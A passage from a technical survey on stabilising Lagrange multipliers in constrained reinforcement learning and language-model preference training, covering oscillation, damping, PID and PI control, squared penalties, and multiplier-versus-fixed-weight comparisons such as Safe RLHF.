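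The overall error, $\sqrt{u^2 + v^2}$, therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.5%, per step. Each step also turns the point $(u, v)$ by about 5.7 degrees, so a full cycle takes about 63 steps, during which the error grows by about 37%.

The swings grow because each update uses an out-of-date value of the other variable. If $v$ uses the new $u$ instead, the cycles stay the same size. Dai and colleagues alternate between updating the model and updating the multiplier. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to ask clarifying questions within a budget for the average number of questions per task. They update the multiplier first and then use its new value to update the model. In the example, that order also keeps the cycles the same size, so alternating stops the growth but not the oscillation.

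### What makes the swings die out

The example has no curvature, meaning that nothing pulls the model towards one particular behaviour for a given weight. A KL penalty supplies that pull. In the earlier two-response example, response A costs 1 and is worth 1 more than response B. Let $p$ be the probability of A and $z = \ln(p/(1-p))$ its log-odds. The gradient of the objective with respect to $z$ is

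$$p(1-p)\,(1 - \lambda - \beta z)$$

Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), the model keeps moving in one direction as long as the multiplier stays on the same side of 1. The penalty adds the term $-\beta z$ to the model's update, which gives the model a stopping point for each value of the multiplier. This term provides damping, meaning that it makes the oscillation die out.

We can add the same effect to the small example by changing the first update to $u \to 0.95u - 0.1v$. Each cycle is then about 27% as large as the one before. Replacing 0.95 with 0.99 would just cancel the growth, and replacing it with 0.8 would eliminate the oscillation. Recipes that set the KL coefficient to zero lack this source of damping.

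Stooke and colleagues give a general version, which they credit to Platt and Barr (1988):

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\, \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

Here $x$ denotes the model's parameters, $f$ the loss that training minimises, $g$ the excess cost and $\alpha$ the multiplier's step size. The equation resembles that of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the parameters towards the threshold, and $A$, which measures curvature, acts as friction. Platt and Barr showed that if the combined loss curves upwards in every direction, the system settles at a solution that meets the constraint. A neural network's loss generally doesn't have this shape everywhere, so the result doesn't guarantee that language models will settle.

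Slowing the multiplier can also prevent oscillation, but it then takes longer to respond. In the damped example, cutting the multiplier's step from 0.1 to 0.001 removes the oscillation, but the error then takes about 330 steps to halve. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs rely on the multiplier moving more slowly than the policy, so the model may break the constraint many times before the penalty takes full effect. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning, warns that an unsuitable step size makes the multiplier oscillate severely. Remedies such as PID control aim to respond quickly without oscillating.

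### The average model and the final model

Rearranging the running total shows why theory often makes promises about the average of a run and not about its end:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (\hat{c}_k - d) = \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

If the multiplier has a floor of zero and never exceeds 2, and the step size is 0.1, the average violation over 1,000 updates is at most 0.02. This limit holds however much the cost swings, because slack in one half of the cycle offsets violations in the other. We can therefore infer very little from it about the last model.

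Moskovitz and colleagues list this as a weakness of their own method. The standard guarantee covers only the averages of the policy and the multipliers, and only in the convex version of the problem. For methods that update the policy itself, they cite Ding and colleagues, whose upper bound on the average constraint violation is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many iterations.

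This matters because developers usually ship a single checkpoint. In a steady cycle like the one in the example, about half the checkpoints are above the threshold. Splitting requests at random among the checkpoints would recover the average, but would require serving many models at once.

Averaging over several runs can hide an oscillation too. Moskovitz and colleagues show one run of their All-PPO variant, which tries to increase two rewards while also capping them, and both the multipliers and the rewards swing widely. They believe this instability is why All-PPO did worse than their other constrained methods. They add that the problem is worst when the threshold lies in the middle of a reward's range. Their main graphs average five runs, which would typically shrink the visible swing by more than half if the runs had equal cycles that were out of phase.

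### Delay and noise in language model training

Delay makes oscillation worse. If the multiplier in the small example responds to the cost from four steps earlier, the swings grow more than fourfold per cycle, compared with 37% per cycle without the delay. In the damped version, which uses the factor of 0.95, the swings shrink by only about 5% per cycle with the same delay, instead of 73%.

Asynchronous generation can create this kind of delay. Some training systems keep their hardware busy by generating responses on one set of machines while another set updates the model. By the time a response arrives, the model may have changed several times, so the multiplier reacts to the cost of an older version. The small example suggests that this could make a stable run oscillate, but the size of the effect in a real run would depend on the step sizes and the damping.

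Using a moving average of the cost also delays the multiplier's response to a change. A plain average of the last nine batches, for example, reflects the model of four batches ago, on average. Dai and colleagues' dual update uses a moving average, which smooths out noise from individual batches but adds this kind of delay.

Optimiser momentum carries part of each past step into the next one. With a momentum of 0.9, the information in a step is on average nine updates old, and with 0.1 it is about a tenth of an update old. Moskovitz and colleagues used 0.1 because higher values made the multipliers "sticky", so that they stayed high too long after the model met a constraint and low too long after it broke one. Their algorithm also passes over each set of sampled conversations five times and updates the multipliers after every minibatch, so the later updates respond to text from a model that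 has since changed.

The functions that keep multipliers within bounds can add further lag. The sigmoid that Moskovitz and colleagues use is nearly flat at both ends. When the underlying value is 4, the multiplier is 0.98 and each update moves that value about 14 times less than it would at the midpoint. Dai and colleagues use

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the measured violation and $\alpha$ the step size. For small steps, the multiplier changes by about $\alpha \lambda^2 J_C$. A multiplier that has fallen to 0.1 therefore rises about 100 times more slowly than one at 1, given the same violation. After a long stretch of safe responses, this rule could be slow to react if the model became unsafe again.

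Poor value estimates early in training can push a multiplier the wrong way. Moskovitz and colleagues found that errors in PPO's early estimates could make a satisfied constraint look violated, or the reverse, so they replaced the estimates with the actual sum of rewards over the rest of each response.

Small batches add noise, which can keep an oscillation going when damping would otherwise end it. Rajput and Vogelstein sampled 32 episodes per iteration and updated the model on minibatches of 8. They say the noisy gradients from such small batches destabilise the multiplier and probably contribute to the differences between runs. For example, two runs with a budget of 0.5 questions reached accuracies of 0.683 and 0.719.

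They didn't test that explanation, and noise in the measured cost can only be part of the cause. Their test results imply that the number of questions varies by about 0.6 from one problem to another, so an average over 32 episodes would typically be off by about 0.11. With their step size of 0.1, an error of that size moves the multiplier by only 0.011. Noise in the model's own updates is probably the bigger problem.

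### What published multiplier curves show

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report multiplier curves that are steadier than the small example might suggest. In Rajput and Vogelstein's runs with budgets of 0.5 and 0.75 questions, the multiplier rose early and then settled at a positive value. With a budget of 1.0, it was positive at some iterations and zero at others, which is unsurprising because the untrained model averaged only 0.86 questions in their tests. With looser budgets, the multiplier stayed at zero.

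Their runs lasted 80 iterations, which may be too short for slow oscillations to show. They also used a KL coefficient of 0.25, far above the 0.001 or zero common in training reasoning models, which may have provided much of the damping.

Du and colleagues plot an even shorter run. They started from a model already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2 and trained it for 20 more steps of 16 examples each. The multiplier rose while the cost was above the threshold and fell once the cost was below it. This is the first part of the cycle described above, but the run ended too soon to show whether the multiplier would settle.

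In a longer run, Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to drive in simulation. They aimed to satisfy each of several constraints, including staying on the drivable area and avoiding collisions, 99% of the time. When they normalised the advantages separately, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. At around step 2,500, the collision multiplier rose sharply because drivable-area compliance had become satisfactory while collision avoidance had got worse. Girgis and colleagues present this as the optimiser shifting its emphasis to where it was needed. It is also an example of lag, since the weight on collisions rose only after the model had begun to collide more. A single jump doesn't show whether the emphasis would have oscillated.

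*QUATRO* (2026) reports the steadiest multiplier curves. It gives each prompt its own multiplier to limit how far an update can move the model. These multipliers changed smoothly and settled without abrupt oscillations, and tighter limits led to larger multipliers. However, a limit on distance is probably an easy case, because distance measures such as KL divergence generally curve upwards near their minimum, so the term $\lambda \nabla^2 g$ in the friction matrix adds damping. A limit on refusals or response length may not add this damping.

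### When an oscillation does harm

The most direct harm is that training may stop at a bad point in the cycle, leaving the final model either over the threshold or so far under it that it loses reward unnecessarily. Comparisons between two methods' final checkpoints also depend partly on where in the cycle each run stopped.

An over-correction can also be hard to reverse. The gradient in the two-response example contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times smaller when $p$ is 0.01 than when it is 0.5. If a high multiplier has almost stopped a coding model from asking questions, few of its training samples will contain questions. The model then has little chance to relearn which questions are useful, even after the multiplier falls.

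Violations during training matter less for most language models than for the robots Stooke and colleagues had in mind, which can damage themselves or their surroundings while they learn. An unsafe answer that goes only to a scoring program does no such damage, but a model that acts on real systems while it trains could. An oscillation is also harmless if it dies out well before the end of the run, or if its peaks stay within a safety margin.

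Developers can avoid a bad final checkpoint by choosing an earlier one. Rajput and Vogelstein evaluated eight checkpoints per run on 52 validation problems and kept the most accurate one that met the question budget. This works only if the validation set is large enough to show reliably whether a checkpoint meets the budget. Their run with a budget of 0.25 questions averaged exactly 0.25 on the validation problems, but 0.417 on the 417 test problems.

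## Which remedies steady the multiplier, and what do they cost?

The best-known remedy, PID control, adjusts the multiplier in response to the current violation and to rises in the constrained quantity, as well as to the running total of violations. It reduced oscillations in experiments with simulated robots, but its gains need tuning, and later tests have given conflicting results on how much it helps. Other remedies limit how far the multiplier can move, penalise the square of the violation, or compute a new multiplier from each batch. In language models, researchers have applied PID-style control mainly to KL divergence and entropy, and have rarely compared it with a constant coefficient.

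### The three terms of the PID rule

Stooke and colleagues compute the multiplier from the measured cost $\hat{c}_k$ of batch $k$:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{c}_k - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\; \hat{c}_k - \hat{c}_{k-1})\big)$$

The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are constants that the developer chooses. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the plain dual update.

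The integral term, $K_I I_k$, is the running total from the plain update. The rule still needs it because no other term can keep the weight above zero once the cost is steady at its threshold. The proportional term, $K_P \Delta_k$, depends only on the current violation and falls to zero when the violation does. The derivative term raises the weight when the cost climbs, even if the cost is still below the threshold. It does not respond when the cost falls, because lowering the weight then would weaken the penalty just as it began to work.

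In this example, the limit is again 500 tokens, all gains are 1, the running total is 0.2, and the previous batch averaged 800 tokens.

| Average tokens in batch | Weight, integral only | Weight, with proportional term | Weight, with all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 600 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 450 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

With the proportional term, the weight falls in the second batch, whereas the plain update still raises it. In the fourth batch, the answers grow again but stay under the limit, and the derivative term raises the weight before they exceed it again.

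The proportional term also adds friction to the spring-like equation from the previous section. If its strength is $b$, the equation becomes

$$\ddot{x} + (A + b\, \nabla g\, \nabla g^{\top})\, \dot{x} + \alpha\, g\, \nabla g = 0$$

The new matrix is positive semidefinite, so it damps changes in cost even where the loss has no curvature. That could help runs without a KL penalty, which lack one source of damping. The derivative term has no such guarantee, and Stooke and colleagues note that it may be prone to instability.

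A large multiplier also makes the model's updates large. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 9$, the reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost 0.9. Ordinary group normalisation already cancels this common factor, but the division matters when advantages are normalised separately. The softmax weights of Girgis and colleagues serve the same purpose.

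The right gains also depend on units. If all rewards become ten times larger, the right multiplier does as well, and gains that worked before are now ten times too small. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's size. In one task they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The learning curves nearly coincided with this correction and differed dramatically without it. But the ratio changes during training, so a steady $\lambda$ no longer means a steady weight. The ratio could also become very large when violations are rare and the cost gradient is small.

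### How large should the gain be?

We can add a proportional term to the small two-variable example, in which the swings grew by 0.5% per step. Let $v$ now be the error in the accumulated part of the multiplier:

$$u \to u - 0.1\,(v + K_P u), \qquad v \to v + 0.1u$$

With $K_P = 1$, each step multiplies the error by $\sqrt{0.91}$, or about 0.954. The error halves about every 15 steps, so little of it remains after one full cycle.

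| Proportional gain | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | oscillates, and the error grows by 0.5% per step |
| 0.1 | oscillates without growing or shrinking |
| 1 | oscillates slightly, and the error halves about every 15 steps |
| 2 | settles fastest, without oscillating |
| 10 | the cost reaches its threshold almost at once, but an error in the accumulated part takes about 68 steps to halve |
| 25 | diverges, as the cost changes sign at each step and grows by about 50% |

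Any gain between 0.1 and about 20 makes this system settle, but if the cost measurement is four steps old, the range shrinks to about 0.5 to 3.3. A gain that works when generation and training alternate could therefore fail in an asynchronous system.

Noise also limits the proportional gain. In Rajput and Vogelstein's runs, sampling error of about 0.11 questions moved the multiplier by only 0.011, because the step size was 0.1. A proportional gain of 1 would add another 0.11, ten times as much. Averaging the cost over several batches reduces the noise but adds delay, which narrows the range of usable gains.

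### Tests on simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated control tasks in which a robot has to reach goals or press buttons and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. They trained with PPO in four environments, using robots that ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints.

In the four-legged button task, the plain multiplier with a step size of 0.01 made the cost oscillate at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 1$ damped the oscillation at all four limits. A wider comparison varied $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude with $K_P$ at 0, 0.25 or 1, averaging four runs per setting. The proportional term reduced total violation over training in every environment for $K_I$ below 0.1. In the four-legged goal task, it also reached combinations of high reward and low violation that the plain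 multiplier did not reach at any step size tested.

In these tasks, slowing the multiplier did not steady it. As $K_I$ rose, the oscillations became faster and smaller and eventually disappeared, but the reward also fell. At $K_I = 0.1$ in the button task, the multiplier jumped between its extremes, which seems to have left the robot few updates for learning the task. With $K_I = 0.001$ and a proportional term, the multiplier was fairly steady and the reward stayed high. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to its limit.

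The score counts violations during training, which matter less for most language models than for robots. The main comparisons are also between two kinds of multiplier. A constant penalty has no feedback loop that could oscillate in this way, but these comparisons don't show whether a tuned one would match the PID runs.

Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, both earned an average reward of 2.91. PID had a lower average cost (13.72 versus 16.65), but its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the plain multiplier.

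Yu and colleagues report more favourable results for PID on HASARD, a benchmark of six first-person visual tasks at three difficulty levels. PID had a higher average reward than the plain multiplier in all 18 settings. It exceeded the cost budget in nine settings, by at most 5%, while the plain multiplier exceeded it in 15, once by 95%. These are archived results with three runs per method.

The same table allows a rough comparison with PPOCost, which subtracts a cost penalty from the reward, apparently at a constant weight. PPOCost exceeded the budget in seven settings and earned almost no reward in three others, as one would expect from a weight not tuned for each task. Yet it beat PID on both reward and cost in two settings, so a tuned constant could have been a strong competitor. On the easiest level of one task, for example, PPOCost earned a reward of 237.7 at a cost of 0.69, while PID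 earned 231.5 at a cost of 43.9.

The gains are harder to set when there are several constraints, because changing one weight also affects the other constrained quantities. *LOCU* (2026) tried gains similar to those of Stooke and colleagues on such a problem, and only a narrow range, around $K_I = 0.001$, tracked the limits fairly stably. *CSPO* (2026) also lists the additional settings as the drawback of PID control.

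### Restraining the running total

Windup is control engineers' term for the excess that a running total builds up while the error keeps the same sign. The floor at zero prevents the multiplier from becoming negative during a long stretch of compliance, and a ceiling prevents it from growing too large during a long stretch of violation. But the ceiling has to be above the multiplier that the constraint requires, which nobody knows in advance. If the ceiling is too low, the model will exceed the threshold permanently.

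Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, found that ordinary PID control did not cure their oscillations. They replaced the total with a weighted average of past violations:

$$I_{k+1} = I_k + w\,(\Delta_k - I_k)$$

An average of the violations cannot exceed the largest one, so it cannot wind up. However, once the cost has been at its threshold for a while, the average and the penalty are both close to zero, so the cost rises again. The system can therefore settle only where some violation remains. In the earlier two-response example, with gains $K_P$ and $K_I$ that add to 10, the average cost would settle at 0.36 instead of the required 0.2.

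Unlike this formula, the algorithm printed in the same paper keeps only the upward steps, so the stored value can rise but never fall. This can keep the weight positive when the violation is zero, but an early spike in cost may leave the weight too high for the rest of the run. The experiments cover two Safety Gym tasks with four runs each. The full method also changes how the agent estimates costs and explores, so its advantage over other methods can't be attributed to the averaging alone.

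A more drastic option is to reset the multiplier to zero as soon as the model meets the constraint. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, point out that this requires an exact measurement of the constraint. Language model training estimates each constraint value by averaging over sampled responses, so a single batch that meets the constraint by chance could remove a penalty that is still needed.

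### PI control, momentum and optimistic updates

Sohrabi and colleagues drop the derivative term and smooth the proportional one:

$$\xi_t = \nu\, \xi_{t-1} + (1 - \nu)\, e_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_0 + \kappa_p\, \xi_t + \kappa_i \sum_{\tau=0}^{t} e_\tau$$

Here $e_t$ is the violation, and $\nu$ sets how much smoothing the proportional term receives. They prove that ordinary momentum on the multiplier is a special case of this rule with a negative proportional gain:

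$$\kappa_p = -\frac{\alpha \beta}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\beta$ the momentum. With a step size of 0.1, the gain is −9 at a momentum of 0.9 and only −0.012 at 0.1. Momentum therefore works against damping, which fits Moskovitz and colleagues' observation that high values made their multipliers sticky.

Optimistic updates, another remedy from the theory of two-player games, are also a special case. They respond to the latest violation plus its latest change, as though the change were about to repeat:

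$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(2e_t - e_{t-1})$$

This is the same rule with $\nu = 0$ and both gains equal to $\eta$. It adds no extra setting, but it ties the damping to the step size. In the small example, the proportional gain would be 0.1, just enough to stop the swings from growing. To get more damping, the developer would also have to speed up the multiplier.

None of Sohrabi and colleagues' experiments involves reinforcement learning. They tuned each method by grid search on a small classification problem with a known answer, and only the PI rule reached the correct multipliers. It needed a proportional gain of at least 1, and higher gains widened the range of usable step sizes.

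They also trained an image classifier with a limit of 30% active weights in each layer. In the results below, a negative violation means that a layer was under this limit.

| Multiplier rule | Test accuracy | Violation across layers, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 84.1% | −27.8 to −5.2 |
| Plain update with resets | 85.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |
| PI control | 86.2% | −1.7 to 0.1 |

The plain update left some layers almost empty, which reduced accuracy. PI control kept the classifier close to the limit, although too large a proportional gain left it above the limit. Because a higher gain always reduced overshoot, Sohrabi and colleagues suggest finding the right gain by bisection. This avoids a grid search but still takes several runs.

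In a third task, on fairness constraints, the PI rule without smoothing gave unstable multipliers. With smoothing ($\nu = 0.99$), training accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 89% for the plain update, and both ended with a maximum violation of around 1.7%. These runs updated the multipliers once per pass through the data, using the exact violation over the whole training set. A language model developer would have to generate a very large number of responses to measure the violation that precisely.

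### Squared penalties

An augmented Lagrangian adds the square of the violation to the loss. For an equality constraint, the terms that involve the cost are

$$\lambda\,(C - d) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(C - d)^2$$

where $C$ is the average cost and $\rho$ the strength of the penalty. Differentiating them gives $\lambda + \rho\,(C - d)$ times the gradient of the cost. The weight on the cost therefore consists of the multiplier plus an immediate response to the violation, exactly as with a proportional gain of $\rho$. The two methods differ mainly when the model takes several steps per measurement, because a PID rule then keeps the weight constant between measurements.

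Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, emphasise that the squared term also makes the problem convex near its solution. This is why a squared penalty can hold a model in one of the dents in the frontier described earlier. They use the squared term to train a network that gives each state its own multiplier. Such networks are especially unstable because an overshoot in one state spreads to similar states. An earlier augmented method had only a limited effect on this instability and often sacrificed task performance.

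The developer still has to choose $\rho$. A small value hardly damps the swings, and a large one makes the penalty so steep that ordinary update steps overshoot. In sampled training, the measured violation and the gradient of the cost also come from the same responses, so their errors are correlated. This biases the update unless the batch is large or the developer uses separate samples for each.

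### A new multiplier from each batch

Yu and colleagues remove the running total altogether. Their method, Structural Dual Adaptation, collects a batch of episodes with rewards $R$ and costs $C$, then finds the multiplier that minimises

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(R - \lambda C)/\tau}\big] + \lambda\,(d - c) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}$$

where $c$ is the average cost, and $\tau$ and $\beta$ are settings. Unless the multiplier is at zero or its ceiling, the solution satisfies

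$$\lambda = \beta\,\big(c + m(\lambda) - d\big)$$

Here $m(\lambda)$ is an average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised reward, since training will reinforce them. The penalty can therefore start before the average cost reaches its limit. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would start when that cost reached half the limit.

This method has no multiplier step size, but it does not in general settle exactly at the constrained optimum. Yu and colleagues prove that it reaches that optimum in a simplified setting if $\beta$ has one particular value, which depends on the unknown optimal multiplier. A suitable $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the costs. Their default, $\beta = 0.1$, suited cost limits between 5 and 50. With that default and costs from 0 to 1, as in a pass/fail safety check, the multiplier could never exceed 0.2, but the two-response example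 needs 2.386.

On a simulated walking task with a cost limit of 25, the method exceeded the limit in 6.7% of training updates, compared with 38.7% for the plain multiplier. The final rewards were almost equal, at 3,200 and 3,206. The method's multiplier moved more than ten times as much per update as the plain one, so a steadier cost does not always require a steadier multiplier.

In each of the 18 HASARD settings, Structural Dual Adaptation met the budget and earned the highest reward of the methods that did. One of these results calls for caution, because a constraint should not normally double the reward. On the easiest level of one task, Structural Dual Adaptation earned 19.46, while unconstrained PPO earned 9.68. The new runs may have differed from the archived ones in more than the multiplier, or the penalty may have happened to help exploration.

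### What language model training already uses

The remedies already common in language model work are simple ones, such as Dai and colleagues' logarithmic updates, Moskovitz and colleagues' sigmoid and low momentum, and Girgis and colleagues' softmax. These bounds stop a penalty from growing without limit, but they can also exclude the right weight. A multiplier confined to values below 1 cannot give the cost a weight of 2.386 unless the developer rescales the cost or lets the reward's weight shrink. A softmax can produce the same ratio by giving the cost about 70% of the total weight and the reward 30%. None of these papers isolates how much its bound contributes to stability.

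PI control has been tried most thoroughly on entropy, which measures how varied a model's word choices are. When entropy falls too low, the model stops exploring new solutions. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, multiply the loss on tokens from successful responses by $1 + \alpha$ and on tokens from unsuccessful ones by $1 - \alpha$, where

$$\alpha_t = K_p\,(H_t - H^*) + K_i \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} (H_k - H^*)$$

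Here $H_t$ is the current entropy and $H^*$ is its target. Reinforcing successes tends to lower entropy, while discouraging failures tends to raise it. Yang and colleagues set the gains to 1 and 0.01 and the target to 0.1, and adjust only tokens that the model gives a probability above 95%. After 100 steps at an entropy of 0.05, each term contributes −0.05, so successes have a weight of 0.9 and failures have a weight of 1.1.

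They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, both on responses from the current model (on-policy) and on responses from an earlier version (off-policy).

| Training data | Controller | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | none (GRPO) | 55.2% |
| On-policy | proportional and integral | 58.7% |
| Off-policy | none (GRPO) | 49.3% |
| Off-policy | proportional only | 52.2% |
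| Off-policy | proportional and integral | 54.7% |

The off-policy rows show the benefit of adding an integral term. Yang and colleagues prove that proportional control alone leaves a lasting error in off-policy training, and in their experiment it failed to hold the entropy at its target.

But GRPO is a weak baseline for judging whether the feedback itself matters, because it amounts to a constant $\alpha$ of zero. No run used a tuned constant $\alpha$, which could have captured part of the gain. The other entropy methods ran at the default settings from their own papers, and the best reached 56.9% on-policy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that developers must set the target entropy by hand for each model and task, and that the method may add little where entropy is already stable.

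*Pixelis* (2026) applies a rule of this type to the KL coefficient of an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons about images:

$$\frac{\beta_{t+1} - \beta_t}{\beta_t} = g_P\, e_t + g_I\, S_t + g_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

Here $e_t$ is the gap between the KL divergence and its target, $S_t$ is the accumulated gap, and $g_P$, $g_I$ and $g_D$ are the proportional, integral and derivative gains. Limits on $\beta$ and $S_t$ guard against windup. The names of the gains are misleading because each update multiplies the previous coefficient, so errors accumulate in $\log \beta$. The "proportional" term therefore acts as integral control, as in Ziegler and colleagues' original controller. The "derivative" terms add up to the current error and supply the damping that proportional control normally provides. This may be why *Pixelis* reports faster settling and less overshoot than with purely proportional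 updates. *Pixelis* does not include a comparison with a constant coefficient.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) also uses PID control to adjust the KL coefficient and confirms that its main findings hold with a fixed coefficient. In one run, the controlled coefficient had a median of 0.13 but ranged from 0.05 to 7.76.

KL and entropy are easier to control because the training system can calculate them from the model's own probabilities. Harmfulness and response length vary more from batch to batch, and a learned cost model may misjudge responses. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no language model experiment that compares a PID multiplier on such a constraint with tuned fixed weights.

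## Do multipliers beat fixed weights when training on human preferences?

Two studies from 2023 found that Lagrange multipliers outperformed fixed weights, but neither isolated the effect of changing the weights. In one, the multiplier methods also had a different objective. In the other, the fixed-weight runs probably balanced the rewards and the KL penalty differently. A later study reports that a fixed penalty beats a multiplier, but that penalty applies only while the measured cost is too high, so it is adaptive too. These results support thresholds and feedback as a practical way to find a good balance, but they don't show that tuned fixed weights would do worse.

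### Conversations with two automatic rewards

Moskovitz and colleagues tested fixed weights and multipliers in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, which used conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The reward for overlap with the real reply was METEOR, a metric that also counts synonyms. The reward for intent was 1 if a classifier found the same intent, such as asking a question, in the model's reply and the real one, and 0 otherwise.

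The evaluation score averaged three measures of overlap with the real text and three of variety. Moskovitz and colleagues designed it to fall when training pushed either reward too far, not to predict human ratings. The experiment is therefore about overoptimising imperfect rewards, a central problem in preference training, but it involves no human judgements.

They compared five methods:

| Method | Objective | Weights that change during training |
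|---|---|---|
| PPO | maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL target | KL coefficient |
| PPO-SAT | bring both rewards to their targets, with a fixed weight on each squared miss | KL coefficient |
| All-PPO | maximise the weighted sum, with a ceiling on each reward | KL coefficient and both multipliers |
| μ-PPO | stay close to the original model, with a minimum for each reward | both multipliers |
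| ξ-PPO | stay close to the original model, with each reward held at its target | both multipliers, which can be negative |

The targets were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. PPO used fixed weights of 0.5 and 1, the best found in ten trial runs. Each method then ran for 128,000 training steps with five random seeds.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. The gap was modest, since the final scores of both PPO and ξ-PPO lie roughly between 0.64 and 0.72.

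Moskovitz and colleagues then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each, and found ξ-PPO more stable. They had tuned PPO's weights for the shorter run, so this partly tests what happens when the training length changes after tuning. A developer who evaluates checkpoints could keep the one from step 128,000, but a method that holds each reward at a target is safer for a developer who can't evaluate often.

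### What else differed between the methods

The PPO baseline had one adaptive weight, a KL coefficient that rose and fell to keep the divergence near 0.5. Only the ratio between METEOR and intent was fixed, so the experiment compares one adaptive weight with two.

The best methods also changed the objective. PPO maximised the weighted reward at a given distance from the original model, while μ-PPO and ξ-PPO minimised the distance at given rewards. In the idealised theory, both approaches find points on the same frontier, so the methods may just have stopped at different points on it. Moskovitz and colleagues describe the ten trial runs as a search over reward weights, so they may not have tuned the KL target. A different target might have brought PPO closer to the others.

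All-PPO, whose multipliers oscillated, is the closest to a like-for-like test because it kept the weighted sum and added multipliers to it. Its weaker results show that adding multipliers alone does not produce the gain.

Negative weights, which let ξ-PPO push a reward back down, can't explain most of the gain either, because μ-PPO beat PPO without them. μ-PPO's intent score kept rising past the target, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest this may be why μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO.

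A simpler explanation is that the targets themselves supplied useful information. When Moskovitz and colleagues set ξ-PPO's targets 10% too low, its score rose faster at first but plateaued at a lower value. Targets 10% too high also hurt performance, because the model kept increasing the rewards past the point where they tracked quality.

PPO-SAT should be a good test of this explanation, since it had the same targets but fixed weights. However, its reward has a flaw. Moskovitz and colleagues write it as

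$$r_{\text{SAT}} = -\sum_i \alpha_i\,(r_i - \theta_i)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is the target and $\alpha_i$ the fixed weight. The intent reward for a single reply is either 0 or 1, and its target is 0.48. A reply with the right intent therefore loses $0.52^2 = 0.270$, while one with the wrong intent loses only $0.48^2 = 0.230$. If they scored each reply this way, training would have slightly favoured the wrong intent. To hold the average at 0.48, the formula would have to square the average miss instead of averaging the squared misses. PPO-SAT's poor result therefore says little about fixed weights.

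The most direct control would have been to freeze the multipliers that ξ-PPO learned and train again. Moskovitz and colleagues did not report such a run. They argued that even the optimal multipliers might fail if held constant, citing Szepesvári's example and their own earlier work. But that example depends on ties, which the KL term in μ-PPO and ξ-PPO breaks. Training with frozen multipliers could still fail because the network is limited or the run is too short, but it would take an experiment to show that.

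### The seven fixed weights in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues compared multipliers with fixed weights more directly, using a 7-billion-parameter model and reward and cost models fitted to human preferences. Their fixed-weight runs, which they call reward shaping, maximised $r - \nu c$, where $r$ is the helpfulness score, $c$ is the harmfulness score and $\nu$ is the constant weight. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100.

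GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model, on helpfulness and harmlessness, giving a win rate for each. Weights of 0.01, 0.5, 5, 10 and 100 improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Dai and colleagues report smaller improvements for them than for Safe RLHF.

Comparing one adaptive run with a curve of fixed-weight results is a good design because it shows the trade-offs that fixed weights offer. However, the curve has few points in the useful range, and a better weight could lie between 1 and 2 or just outside that interval. The duality argument also concerns average scores, while the graph plots win rates, so a model could have the best possible average reward for its average cost without having the best pair of win rates.

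Dai and colleagues also plotted the multiplier during the first of Safe RLHF's three rounds of training. It started at 1 and fell after the model met the safety constraint. They say this reduction prevented over-optimisation for harmlessness. The multiplier could also have worked as a schedule, with more weight on safety early and less later. They did not report a run with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final or average value, which would have been a more informative baseline than a weight of 100.

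The training losses may have differed too. Safe RLHF splits the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost, then divides the combined loss by $1 + \lambda$. In effect, each response is scored by

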